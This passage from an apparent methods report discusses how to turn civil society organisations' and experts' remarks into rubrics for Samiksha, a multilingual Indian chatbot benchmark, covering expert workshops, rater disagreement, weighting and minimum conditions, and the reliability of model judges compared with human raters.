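Each session opened with a short description of Samiksha. The experts then rated answers to a small set of queries for relevance and usefulness, accuracy and safety, and cultural sensitivity, and compared the answers to one another. Finally, they openly discussed the answers and their own experience with metrics and safeguards.

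This format suited the experts better than the data workers' rubric would have, because it included accuracy and safety, which they were qualified to judge. Hamna and colleagues had concluded after the pilot that experts needed their own rubric. However, the experts rated the answers against ready-made criteria before the open discussion, which may have influenced what they discussed.

The health experts were firm that a chatbot should not prescribe treatment, give doses or write long descriptive explanations. When a problem is urgent, the chatbot also should not suggest yoga or home remedies alongside the advice to see a doctor. People who fear what a doctor might find could take the remedy and put off the visit. The experts called this "Fear of Finding Out".

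Data workers would probably not have raised the point about home remedies, because an answer that recommends both a doctor and a soothing home remedy looks more complete than one that only recommends a doctor. Only someone who has seen patients delay going to a doctor would recognise the danger of suggesting a remedy.

In finance, the experts said many answers assumed people understood financial terms and could use a bank. Low-income users, especially women in rural and semi-urban areas, often borrow informally and may lack documents or be unable to travel. The experts wanted a chatbot to find out why someone needs money and how much before it gives advice. They also wanted simple worked examples with realistic sums, and a clear statement that a chatbot is not a financial expert.

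The education experts discussed careers advice, where models tended to recommend mainstream courses in digital technology or AI as a route to a stable job. A CSO from the north-east Indian state of Nagaland said that young people there generally hope to move to bigger cities and take beauty and spa courses. The models' answers did not reflect this.

Turning a remark like the one about Nagaland into a criterion can take a lot of interpretation. A rule that careers answers must mention beauty courses would be absurd for most users. The CSO was also describing what young people want, so the team should check with young people before relying on the remark. A more general criterion might be that the answer either fits the work and training that people from the user's area pursue or asks where the user lives. Raters using the existing question about local context could catch the problem only if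 they knew Nagaland, because a rater elsewhere in India might see nothing wrong with advice to study computing.

Bhat and colleagues held the workshops partly to refine the evaluation criteria, but they present no revised rubric. The data workers' rubric already had an item that overlaps with the warning against long explanations. It had no items for the other health "don'ts", so a well-written answer that gives a dose could still get full marks. Of the five models in a closer analysis, only Gemma, a Google model, consistently included disclaimers, and the rubric had no item that gave credit for them.

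Firm "don'ts" should be the easiest advice to turn into criteria, since a rater needs no medical training to notice a dose or a home remedy. But the team would have to agree with the experts on what each one covers. For example, a ban on giving doses could penalise an answer that explains how much water to mix with a packet of rehydration salts, which a parent caring for a child with diarrhoea needs to know.

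The researchers got more from discussing a few questions in depth than from covering many quickly. For future sessions, they suggest collecting numerical ratings separately so that the experts can spend their time explaining them. They regret relying mainly on English answers, because they also wanted to judge the wording of answers in Marathi or Hindi.

### Rubrics from hour-long workshops with three communities

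Samiksha's researchers wrote one rubric for thousands of queries, while Johnson and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each of six objects, to judge whether AI-generated images depicted the object appropriately. Hamna, the lead author of the Samiksha pilot paper, also worked on Johnson's study.

The participants were 10 blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Members of the research team belonged to each community and chose two objects for it:

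- a guide cane and a braille notetaker, for the participants in the UK
- the *Pallanguzhi*, a board game, and the *Mridangam*, a drum, for Tamil Nadu
- the *Kasavu* saree and the *Chundan Vallam*, a racing boat, for Kerala

In hour-long workshops, participants considered a mix of generated images and real photographs, 10 for each assistive device and 16 for each Indian object. Facilitators described the images to those who could not see them. For each image, participants said whether it could represent the object to the general public, and why. They then listed the features that mattered most and gave their reasons.

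The researchers separated the visible features from the reasons. They dropped features that participants disagreed about strongly, such as red reflective tape on a cane, or considered less essential, which left five to ten criteria for each object. An image of a guide cane, for example, had to show a long, straight stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom. It could not show a curved handle, a wooden walking stick or the stripes of a candy cane. An image passed only if it met every criterion.

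The researchers grouped the criteria under two reasons, which were similar in all three communities. The object had to look as if it would work, and people had to be able to tell it apart from more familiar things. One participant said of the Kasavu saree that "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree."

Keeping the reason for each criterion makes the rubric easier to revise. If a new model draws a guide cane with a fault the rubric doesn't list, the team can ask whether a blind person could still use the cane.

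When a researcher applied the finished rubrics to the workshop images, the results matched the participants' majority judgement for more than 80 percent of the images. This is encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that they used the same judgements to write the rubrics. A stronger test would use new images and new participants.

The published rubric omits a clear preference that blind participants expressed about braille notetakers. Some notetakers have an ordinary QWERTY keyboard and others have braille keys. Participants consistently preferred images with braille keys, which emphasise touch and fit their campaign for accessible technology. Johnson and colleagues cite this preference as an example of why participation matters even when a model can describe an object correctly. But the rubric accepts either keyboard, so an image scores no higher for showing braille keys.

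The researchers also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write a rubric for each object. Its rubric for the saree was fairly close to the community's. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required "a display for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person. Its rubric for the drum left out the black disc on the drumhead that gives the instrument its tone. The people who compared the two sets had helped create the community rubrics, so this was not a blind test, but these two errors are hard to dispute.

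Johnson and colleagues suggest using such rubrics as a quick check. Community members can correct a model's draft if they think it is broadly right, and the team needs a workshop only if the draft is badly wrong. This would save time, though people who only correct a draft may not mention preferences that it gives them no reason to discuss.

Finally, the researchers tested whether GPT-4o could apply the community rubrics. Five image models produced 50 new images of each object. A researcher and GPT-4o both scored them. The last column shows how often a program that rejected every image would have agreed with the researcher.

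| Object | Images the researcher passed | GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher | Agreement from rejecting every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o agreed with the researcher on 78 to 88 percent of images, but it did better than rejecting every image only for the guide cane. When most images fail, a program that rejects everything can reach high agreement without recognising a single good image. For the Pallanguzhi, GPT-4o recognised only 22 percent of the images the researcher had passed. None of the boat images was acceptable, but GPT-4o passed 17 percent of them.

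GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher varied widely between criteria. It was 98 percent on whether a cane was white, but only 39 percent on whether the braille was valid. The model had the most trouble with shapes, arrangements and materials, and many of the criteria it judged badly were very important to participants. Newer models may do better, and a team can find out which criteria still need a human judge by testing the model on each one separately.

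### Separating facts from delivery

A workshop for every object is feasible for six objects, but not for Samiksha's thousands of queries. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) divides its criteria in a way that could help. The benchmark contains 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, adapted from Reddit posts. Each question has its own factual criteria, and all questions share "delivery" criteria such as tone, simplicity and relevance.

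One question asks why governments can't find all the bridges to Tor, a network that hides what people do online. Bridges are unlisted entry points that make it harder to see that someone is using Tor. An answer earns five points for explaining that a complete list is difficult to obtain, and another five if it avoids saying that bridges do not conceal the use of Tor. These criteria would be useless for a question about a hacked account, but a frightened user needs a calm and manageable answer in either case.

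Most of what Samiksha's CSOs asked for concerns delivery in this sense. Plain language, reassurance and respect for family circumstances matter whether the question is about dengue or contraception. In an hour, a CSO could help define six or seven such criteria, which raters could then apply to every health query. Doctors would still have to write the facts for each question, which would cost much more.

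Some requests fall between the two groups. The rule against early diagnosis applies to all health queries, but what counts as early depends on the symptoms. The team could use the same rule for all of these queries and add a note where "early" needs explaining.

However, Meiklejohn and colleagues found that a model judge agreed with experts less closely on delivery than on factual criteria. The correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' was 0.78 for delivery and 0.96 for the factual criteria, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell exactly together. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions until its agreement with the experts stopped improving. The criteria that CSOs are best placed to supply may therefore be the ones that most need human raters.

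*HelpBench* also illustrates the risk of dividing advice too strictly by subject. The researchers left out criteria for any part of a question that wasn't about privacy, safety or security, such as a relationship. This kept the rubrics within their expertise. But someone who fears that a partner is tracking her phone has both a security problem and a relationship problem, and advice to remove the tracker might put her in danger if he notices it is gone.

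### Rubrics drafted by models

To save effort, a team might ask a language model to draft the criteria for each question. *HelpBench* let its experts start from drafts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, but the experts still did most of the thinking. For each question, one expert wrote the rubric using product documentation, other online sources and sometimes their own tests of the software. A second expert then checked it, often making extensive changes.

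*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared such drafts with rubrics written by physicians, using questions from HealthBench. It first confirmed that model judges preferred a physician's answer to a poor one more often when they had criteria for the particular question than when they had five general ones, such as accuracy and completeness. With the general criteria, the judges often ticked the same items for both answers. This resembles the Samiksha pilot, in which raters gave most answers top marks. However, the poor answers came from a model that had received criteria for unrelated questions, which made them unusually easy to catch with specific criteria.

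The study then had a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, write the criteria itself. By one measure of similarity, 56 percent of the physicians' criteria had no close match in the model's drafts, and 56 percent of the model's criteria had none in the physicians' rubrics. Some of the model's unmatched criteria may have been reasonable ideas that the physicians hadn't included.

In one example, a woman is in labour at a rural health post that has no surgical unit. The physicians wanted the answer to tell her to arrange transport with the staff there, and they deducted points for advice on manoeuvres that a woman in labour could not perform on herself. The model's rubric sensibly included a transfer and warning signs, but little else about her situation.

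Several of the model's criteria also had the wrong sign. One gave minus five points to an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications". HealthBench deducts points when an answer meets a negative criterion, so a safe answer would lose points. Such mistakes may help explain why the answers in Dhole's test averaged slightly below zero with the model's rubrics, compared with 0.37 with the physicians'.

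Giving the model up to 20 rubrics that physicians had written for similar questions improved its drafts. The share of physicians' criteria with no match in the drafts fell from 56 to 41 percent, and scores from the drafts agreed more closely with scores from the physicians' rubrics. But the drafts also became more repetitive. One criterion might reward an answer for advising a transfer and another penalise an answer for failing to, which counts the same point twice.

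Dhole's result suggests that a team could give a model the few query–rubric pairs a busy CSO can write as examples, have it draft criteria for similar queries, and ask the CSO to correct the drafts. Nobody in these studies tried this with CSOs, and a dozen pairs would offer far fewer close matches than the large collection Dhole used. A stronger model would probably write better drafts, but it would still lack knowledge that only the CSO has.

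### Tracing each criterion to a remark

The team should be able to show where each criterion came from, whoever drafts the rubric. A simple table is enough if it has a row or column for every remark about what makes an answer good or bad. The example below uses two remarks from the Samiksha pilot. The entries from "Agreed definition" down are invented.

| | Asking back | Early diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
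| Remark in the notes | People rarely give full information at first, so the chatbot should ask | A chatbot shouldn't immediately diagnose blood cancer or PCOD |
| Kind of statement | Report of how people write, followed by a professional judgement | Professional judgement |
| Agreed definition | The answer asks for a fact that could change the advice | The answer doesn't present one disease as the cause when the message leaves others open |
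| Criterion | Asks at least one such question | Names a disease as the definite cause (loses points) |
| What the score leaves out | Whether the chatbot uses the reply | Whether the diagnosis was correct |
| CSO's correction | If symptoms are urgent, send the person to hospital before asking anything | "This could be PCOD" is fine if the answer mentions other causes |

The table should also include remarks that produced no criterion, with the reason they didn't. If Samiksha's team had entered "cannot test in a single message" beside the request that the model ask the user questions, a CSO reading the table might have suggested checking for a question in the reply. Readers of the published benchmark would also have known that a model could score high without asking any.

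The team should then check the table in the other direction, looking for criteria without a remark. Some will come from the researchers, such as an item on spelling mistakes. That is fine as long as the team doesn't describe those criteria as the community's. If an organisation's remarks would make it easy to identify, the team can publish its role, such as "maternal health charity", instead of its name.

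Even when the table lists a criterion for every request, some criteria may not work. To check one, the team can write two short answers that differ only in the behaviour the CSO asked for. For example, one might tell a woman with irregular periods that she has PCOD, and the other that several conditions could cause this and a doctor can test for them. The CSO says which it prefers, and raters who haven't seen the interview remark score both. If the two answers get the same score, the rubric doesn't capture the CSO's request.

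## What to do when organisations disagree

Asking CSOs which of two answers they prefer settles a criterion only if they all choose the same one. In Samiksha's health pilot, Hamna and colleagues recorded two conflicts. One CSO favoured a reassuring answer, even if it might be slightly misleading, while another wanted a complete answer with references. The CSOs also reported that community health workers liked short answers, but patients and caregivers preferred longer ones.

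The organisations disagree about length because they have different audiences in mind, and both audiences can have what they want. Suppose a pregnant woman's blood pressure is 150 over 95. A health worker visiting her may need only two lines, telling him to send her to a clinic today and to ask about headaches or blurred vision. The woman may want to know what the numbers mean, whether the baby is in danger and what the clinic will do.

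The conflict over reassurance is a dispute about values, because both CSOs could be thinking of the same patient. A man who has just started TB treatment might ask whether he will get better. A helpline wants the chatbot to tell him he will be cured. A clinic wants it to say that most people who finish the treatment recover but that some strains resist the usual drugs, and to give a source. A rater who knows that he is a patient still can't tell which organisation is right.

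Some of this dispute may be factual. The helpline may believe that frightened patients stop taking their tablets, and the clinic's records could help to test that. Some of the dispute may also disappear when the team shows both organisations an answer that is accurate and kind. The remaining question is whether a chatbot may mislead someone slightly for his own good, and data about patients' behaviour cannot settle it.

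### How often experts disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* found that physicians applying the benchmark's shared criteria disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. The paper covers 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. HealthBench's developers had reported agreement of 55 to 75 percent between physicians, using a different calculation.

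Criteria about seeking missing context caused the most disagreement, at 30 percent of cases. A team that rewards follow-up questions, as Samiksha's CSOs wanted, should expect raters to disagree about that criterion.

Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly have helped, because consistent differences between individuals explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in their judgements. People also judge the same case differently on different occasions. The analysis cites a study in which pathologists looked at the same biopsy twice and, for one borderline diagnosis, repeated their first judgement only 53 percent of the time. Before concluding that two CSOs disagree, a team could show each of them a few of the same answers again some weeks later.

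Missing information made disagreement more likely. Physicians disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases when the user's message was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2 percent when nothing was uncertain and 13.4 percent when medical knowledge itself was uncertain. This is a good reason to tell raters who is asking. But these categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so most disputes would probably remain even if raters knew this.

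Disagreement usually isn't caused by carelessness. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between AI answers. The annotators disagreed on more than 30 percent of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to plain error.

### Merging the demands into general criteria

Samiksha merged the CSOs' demands into four general criteria. A health worker and a patient could both accept the pilot's criterion on completeness and conciseness but still score the same answer differently. The 2026 rubric separates "too long" from "too short", but each rater still decides what counts as either. The raters are data workers judging as ordinary users, so the health workers' preference for short answers probably has little effect on the scores.

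The pilot's merged rubric had no criterion for reassurance, so it was closer to what the CSO that wanted complete answers had asked for. That may have been the right choice, but the team did not present it as a choice between two organisations.

Merging the organisations' criteria into one rubric takes little time, so it suits a team that has only a few hours with each CSO. It also gives every model the same test. However, raters have to settle the disagreement themselves, and readers of the score cannot see how they did it.

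Even a long written standard doesn't settle such conflicts. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI models judged whether 5,000 answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Any two of them agreed on only 68 to 77 percent of the answers. One disagreement was over whether an answer that deliberately left out some information was still factual, which is similar to what the two CSOs disagreed about.

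If two CSOs disagree about what a criterion should reward, clarifying its wording may only make every model judge apply one side's view more consistently. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure that splits a rubric into small criteria, finds the ones on which judges disagree most, and has a language model clarify them. Afterwards the judges agreed more with one another, but no more with people than before.

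### Writing criteria for each audience

For the conflict over length, the team can label each query as coming from a health worker, patient or caregiver, and use different criteria for each. Bhat and colleagues report that health experts in Samiksha's later workshops wanted chatbots to find out which of these the user was.

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such labels. One of their example questions is "Is coffee good for you?", and a good answer depends on whether the person has high blood pressure. They took 3,580 queries from five datasets, and three language models all classified 1,881 of them as needing more context. The models then generated follow-up questions and answers to supply it. When evaluators saw this context, agreement rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points among people and 3 to 10 among model judges. In some comparisons,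 the context also changed which of two models ranked higher.

The team also has to decide whether to show the label to the chatbot. Showing it only to the raters tests which audience the chatbot writes for by default, while showing it to the chatbot as well tests whether it can adapt. Malaviya and colleagues tried both. A health charity choosing a model for its own staff would care more about the second result, because the charity can tell the chatbot who its users are.

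The main drawback is the extra work. Writing three versions of all 23,785 Samiksha queries would produce 71,355, though many would need only one. Someone also has to ask each audience what it wants. Model judges may also not use the labels well. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), extra information about the user's request consistently improved safety judgements on one set of prompts but had no significant effect on another.

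### Weights and minimum conditions

Labels don't help with the dispute over reassurance, but the team can include both demands in the rubric and give each a weight. The following example is hypothetical. The TB patient receives two answers:

- Answer A says, "Don't worry, you will be completely cured. Take your tablets every day."
- Answer B says that most people who finish treatment recover, explains drug resistance and side effects, and cites a national guideline. It is correct but rather cold.

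The helpline and the clinic agree on how well each answer does on three criteria, scored from 0 to 10.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 9 | 4 |
| Completeness, with sources | 4 | 9 |
| Plain language | 8 | 6 |

The organisations disagree only about how much each criterion should count. To get an answer's total, the team multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. With the helpline's weights, answer A gets (0.6 × 9) + (0.2 × 4) + (0.2 × 8) = 7.8.

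| Whose weights | Reassurance | Completeness | Plain language | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline | 60% | 20% | 20% | **7.8** | 5.4 |
| Clinic | 20% | 60% | 20% | 5.8 | **7.4** |
| Average of the two | 40% | 40% | 20% | **6.8** | 6.4 |
| Average, with 5 points moved to completeness | 35% | 45% | 20% | 6.55 | **6.65** |

Averaging the weights makes answer A win because of its plainer language, which the organisations never argued about, so the compromise is less fair than it looks. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. With plain language fixed at 20 percent, answer A wins only if reassurance counts for more than 36 percent, and nobody could say with confidence that it deserves 40 percent rather than 35.

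Now suppose the team adds a minimum condition, which an answer must meet whatever its other merits. If the condition is that answers must not promise a cure, answer A fails and answer B wins under every set of weights, including the helpline's.

The health experts in Samiksha's workshops wanted limits of this kind, such as a ban on giving doses. An average cannot enforce them, because high marks on other criteria can offset a failure. Samiksha's overall score is the plain mean of four marks, each from 1 to 3. If an answer gets full marks for content, language and local knowledge, but the rater would not trust it without an expert's check, it scores (3 + 3 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 2.5. That is only 0.07 below the average for the 14 models that people rated, which was 2.57.

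Each minimum condition gives its author a veto. If the helpline replied that no answer may score below 5 for reassurance, answer B would fail as well and the patient would have no acceptable answer. Rater mistakes also add up across conditions. If a benchmark has ten conditions and raters wrongly fail a good answer on each one 2 percent of the time, independently, about 18 percent of good answers will be marked as failing at least one. The team should therefore keep the list short and report how often each model breaks each condition, so that one doubtful judgement doesn't erase an answer's whole score.

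A demand belongs on the list if breaking it could do harm that no other quality makes up for. Demands about length don't qualify, and demands to avoid a cold tone usually don't either. In the hypothetical, I think a demand to avoid false promises about treatment has a strong claim to be included.

A counsellor who knows the man can judge how much he is ready to hear and correct any false impression the following week. A chatbot makes the same promise to strangers, including people whose TB turns out to be drug-resistant. The rubric can rule out false promises and still reward reassurance among truthful answers, which gives the helpline much of what it wanted.

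### Agreeing on the rules

Organisations can vote on which criteria to keep. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark for medical conversations, three experts independently vote to keep or delete each proposed criterion and suggest changes. A criterion stays if at least two experts vote to keep it. *MedDialogRubrics* then merges overlapping criteria and revises the wording using the experts' comments.

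Voting is quick and easy to explain, but the result depends on which CSOs the team invited. If a panel has two clinics and one patients' association, the clinics can delete every criterion that only the patients' association wants. If there are only two organisations and they disagree, the vote is tied. Unless the team publishes the votes, readers of the finished rubric also can't tell a criterion that passed by two votes to one from one that everybody supported.

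To set weights, each organisation could divide 100 points among the criteria and explain its choice, then revise the numbers after hearing the others. They should finish before anyone sees the models' scores. Otherwise, someone who prefers a particular model could choose weights that make it win.

### One score or several

A single score helps people who have to choose one model. A state health department that can use only one model for its helpline may not be able to choose from a table of separate scores from six charities. Separate scores also let each developer advertise its model's best score. Readers who find several numbers confusing may average them anyway, which gives every organisation equal weight even though no one has justified doing so.

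A single score can hide differences that matter to particular users. In Samiksha's human ratings, a different model led on each of the four measures: Qwen3-235B-Instruct on content, Gemma on language, Qwen3-Next-Instruct on trust and Kimi-K2 on local knowledge. Overall, the best and worst models were only 0.25 points apart on the three-point scale.

Equal weights don't give the four measures equal influence on the ranking. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.30 points for local knowledge and 0.23 for content, so local knowledge could move models further apart.

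Rankings also depend on how raters give their judgements. GPT-5 came last when raters scored answers one at a time, but second when they chose between two answers. This may be because raters choosing between two answers can weigh their merits as they like, whereas the overall score gives each of the four measures equal weight.

Xu and colleagues draw a comparison with courts, which issue one binding ruling but also record the judges' dissents. A benchmark could likewise publish one main score for a stated purpose, such as choosing a chatbot for TB patients, alongside the scores under each organisation's own weights. If the same model ranks first under every set of weights, the dispute doesn't affect the choice; otherwise, the health department knows it has to take a side.

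*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that combining people's labels can build in the majority's view, and evaluates models separately on items where people agreed and items where they didn't. A benchmark team could likewise separate queries on which the CSOs' rubrics favour the same answer from those on which they favour different ones. A model that does badly on the first group has a problem regardless of which organisation is right about the second.

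Different groups should decide different questions. The team can ask health workers and patients directly how long their own answers should be. Clinicians should decide which medical statements are unsafe and give evidence that others can check. Patients have the strongest claim to decide how much reassurance the chatbot gives, because it would comfort or mislead them. A patients' association could hear from both the helpline and the clinic, then choose the weights. The researchers can calculate how much the ranking depends on that choice, but if they choose the weights themselves, they should say so when they publish them.

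## Whether the scores keep what the organisations meant

Once a team has settled its criteria and weights, people or model judges apply them to thousands of answers, and the scores depend on how they interpret each criterion. Samiksha's pilot rubric, for instance, had no item for reassurance. A rater who cares about reassurance could still mark a cold answer down under helpfulness, while another could give the same answer full marks.

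### Rating one answer or comparing two

In Samiksha's standalone rating, the rater read one answer and marked it on each criterion. In its pairwise rating, the rater read two answers to the same question and picked the better one. In the 2026 expansion, people could also say that both answers were good or both were bad.

Hamna and colleagues report that the pilot's data workers found comparisons quicker and easier. But a choice between two answers doesn't show which quality decided it. If a CSO worries that chatbots overwhelm people with detail, a standalone rubric can include an item on length, but a preference for answer A over answer B may have nothing to do with length. A model can also win many comparisons with poor answers if the other models' answers are worse.

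### How Samiksha calculates a score

The expansion's standalone ratings turn into points like this:

| Measure | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | No listed problem | One problem | Two or more |
| Language | No listed problem | One problem | Two or more |
| Trust | Would trust it completely | Would trust it after checking | Would want an expert to check |
| Local knowledge | Complete understanding | Partial understanding | None |

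The overall score is the mean of the four scores. Suppose a chatbot tells the person with low blood pressure to see a doctor before the Shivratri fast and drink plenty of water during it. A rater ticks "missing important details" (2), because some people fast without water, and finds no fault with the language (3). She would trust the advice after checking it (2), and thinks it shows a partial understanding of her local context (2). The overall score is 2.25.

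Another rater could object to the same omission but give a lower score, because the list of content problems also includes an answer that "doesn't fully answer the question". A rater who ticks both boxes gives 1 point for content instead of 2, and the overall score falls to 2.0. Ticking a third or fourth problem doesn't lower the score further. Bhat and colleagues' formula counts the problems, although they describe the content and language scores as weighted averages of the options raters select.

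There is a more serious difficulty with local knowledge. A rater who thinks that nobody in her area would ask the question can choose "unable to judge", which the team records as −1. The formula for the overall score averages all four numbers, and Bhat and colleagues mention no step that removes the −1 first. Leaving it in would have a large effect:

| Answer | Other three marks | Score with −1 left in | Score with −1 removed |
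|---|---|---|---|
| The fasting answer | 2, 3, 2 | 1.5 | 2.33 |
| A faultless answer | 3, 3, 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

If the −1 is kept, the chatbot loses a full point for a fault in the question. A perfect answer to a question that seems out of place then scores the same as an answer with middling marks on everything.

An answer whose other marks average 2.57, the mean for all models rated by people, would lose 0.89 points. If raters chose "unable to judge" 10 percentage points more often for one model than for another, the first model's mean would fall by about 0.09 points relative to the second's, over a third of the gap between the best and worst models. The effect would largely cancel out if every model had answered the same queries for the same raters, but people rated about 4,000 answers from each of five models and only about 1,000 from each of the others.

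The team may have removed the −1s without saying so. A benchmark should exclude them from the mean and publish how many there were, since a high number in one language would also suggest that the queries need revising.

### People's two verdicts on GPT-5

Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a Chinese model, had the highest mean score in the human standalone ratings, at 2.68. GPT-5 had the lowest, 0.25 points below it. Moving one of an answer's four marks by one step changes its score by 0.25, so the gap between the best and worst models was equivalent to one step on one mark per answer.

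Most of the 14 models scored closer together than that, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Two people rated many of the answers, and the top three models came in the same order whichever person's marks the researchers used, though the order in the middle was less stable. The gap between models also varied by language, from 0.17 points in Kannada to 0.73 in Assamese, so the choice of model matters much more to an Assamese speaker than you would expect from the overall table.

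In pairwise rating, however, GPT-5 came second, just behind Google's Gemma, and it was first in Kannada and Telugu.

Bhat and colleagues' closer reading of the answers may explain the two verdicts. GPT-5's answers tended to be long and full of jargon and abbreviations, and gave little advice that suited users in India. For example, one person had joined a company on a contract that never stated the salary, was earning very little and felt unable to quit. GPT-5 suggested talking to the personnel department, resigning and claiming unpaid wages. Someone rating a single answer has boxes to tick if it is too long or hard to understand, but someone comparing two answers might prefer the fuller one despite its faults.

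If so, the standalone ratings are closer to what the CSOs asked for, which included plain language and no overload. But they are closer only because the rubric has items for both. It has no item for diagnosing too early, and neither method reliably penalises that.

The methods also give different impressions of how good the answers are. Standalone ratings averaged 2.57 out of 3, but when people compared two answers, they said both were bad in 23.8 percent of cases (39.3 percent in Tamil) and both were good in only 0.6 percent. This may be partly because people who liked both answers usually still chose one. Standalone raters may also be lenient. The pilot's data workers gave more critical feedback once they understood that they were evaluating the chatbot, not being evaluated themselves.

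### What the model judges preferred

The pilot used two model judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M. Hamna and colleagues found that the judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's scores, which is close to 0, or no linear relationship.

Agreement was weakest on helpfulness, at 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Sarvam-M. Helpfulness was also the criterion closest to the CSOs' requests about family circumstances and nearby care. The judges gave almost every answer high marks, while people marked answers down for missing information, small factual errors and weaknesses in the particular language.

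For the expansion, Bhat and colleagues used four judges whose weights are public: Qwen3-235B-Instruct, Sarvam-M, Kimi-K2 and Gemma. All four were also among the models under test. In standalone rating, these judges scored GPT-5 highest at 2.78, only 0.01 above Qwen3-235B-Instruct.

GPT-5's lead in pairwise rating was much larger. Bhat and colleagues turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. GPT-5 had 2489 and the runner-up, Kimi-K2, had 2143, which on the usual Elo scale means GPT-5 would win about 88 percent of comparisons between them. People's choices were far less one-sided, and their favourite, Gemma, won 54.5 percent of its comparisons.

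To compare the judges' ranking with people's, the researchers used Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of models and counts how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order and how many in opposite orders:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The result was 0.27. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so if there were no ties, the judges and people ranked 58 pairs in the same order and 33 in the opposite order. Two unrelated rankings of 14 models would agree at least this well about one time in ten.

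GPT-5 accounts for much of the disagreement between the judges and people. If the 0.27 refers to the standalone rankings, the judges placed GPT-5 above all 13 other models and people placed it below all 13, which accounts for 13 of the 33 pairs they ordered differently. Without GPT-5, tau would be (58 − 20) / 78, or 0.49, so the judges were a better guide to how people ranked the other 13 models than to how they ranked the full set.

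Bhat and colleagues call the disagreement the "GPT-5 paradox" and suspect that the judges favour something in the way GPT-5 writes. That may be right, but the paradox depends on treating the standalone ratings as people's real opinion. In pairwise rating, the judges ranked GPT-5 first and people ranked it second.

The raters and the model judges also received different instructions for the pairwise comparisons. The judges were given five criteria, including accuracy and safety, and could answer only A, B or "not sure", so they could not mark both answers as bad. A team testing whether a model can replace its raters should give both the same instructions and answer options.

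### Judging local relevance without local information

The judges gave local knowledge the highest average of the four measures, 2.72 out of 3, with a top score of 2.99. People found larger differences between models on local knowledge than on any other measure.

The judge's instructions gave the language and topic, and told it to infer the cultural context from the language and the question. For many queries, these aren't enough. If a judge assumes that the Bengali speaker with the electricity bill lives in Bangladesh, it will rate advice about Bangladeshi payment services as well informed, though a person in Kolkata would see at once that it is useless. A judge also couldn't infer that a careers question came from Nagaland unless the query included that detail.

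Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the judges could not meaningfully assess cultural relevance, but they kept the item so that the judges' task would match people's. This makes the two sets of scores easier to compare, although a quarter of each judge's overall score comes from an item the researchers did not expect it to assess properly.

A team could give the judge the missing information, such as the user's state and a short note from a CSO on which payment services people there use. The judge could then check the answer against facts, which is easier than guessing about a culture. It would still miss anything the CSO left out of the note. For queries that depend on family or custom, a rater from the area is probably the only reliable choice.

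### Showing judges what people thought

Bhat and colleagues tried to make two of the judges score more like people by adding human-rated answers to the judges' instructions. Each example had the same subject and language as the answer under review, and both human raters had fully agreed on its rating.

Sarvam-M's agreement with people, measured by tau, rose by 80 percent and became statistically significant, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in its ranking. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which already agreed more closely with people, improved only a little.

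This repair takes little effort and seems worth trying, but sixth is still a long way from last. Examples on which everyone agrees also give the judge little help with the answers people disagree about. Because the examples came from data workers, they move the judge's scores closer to data workers' opinions, which may differ from the CSOs'. If data workers favour an answer that suggests a home remedy alongside a visit to the doctor, the examples will make the judge more likely to score it highly. To include the health experts' objection, the team would need examples that the experts had marked.

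### Newer judges

The judges in both rounds of Samiksha date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on Samiksha, tested newer models on the pilot's ratings in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. The April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 had a correlation of only 0.12 with people. Sarvam-M's correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.18 when its instructions included human-rated examples. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, but the results give no reason to assume that a more capable model will rate more like a data worker.

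A low correlation with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another. The pilot's released ratings don't identify the raters, so Mukherjee and colleagues used data from Samiksha's predecessor, Pariksha, where three people had rated each answer independently. Their analysis covered 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages and five judges. The table shows the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

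| Measure | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality: does the answer meet requirements that can be checked? | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability: does the language sound natural? | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations: does the answer include unsupported content? | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

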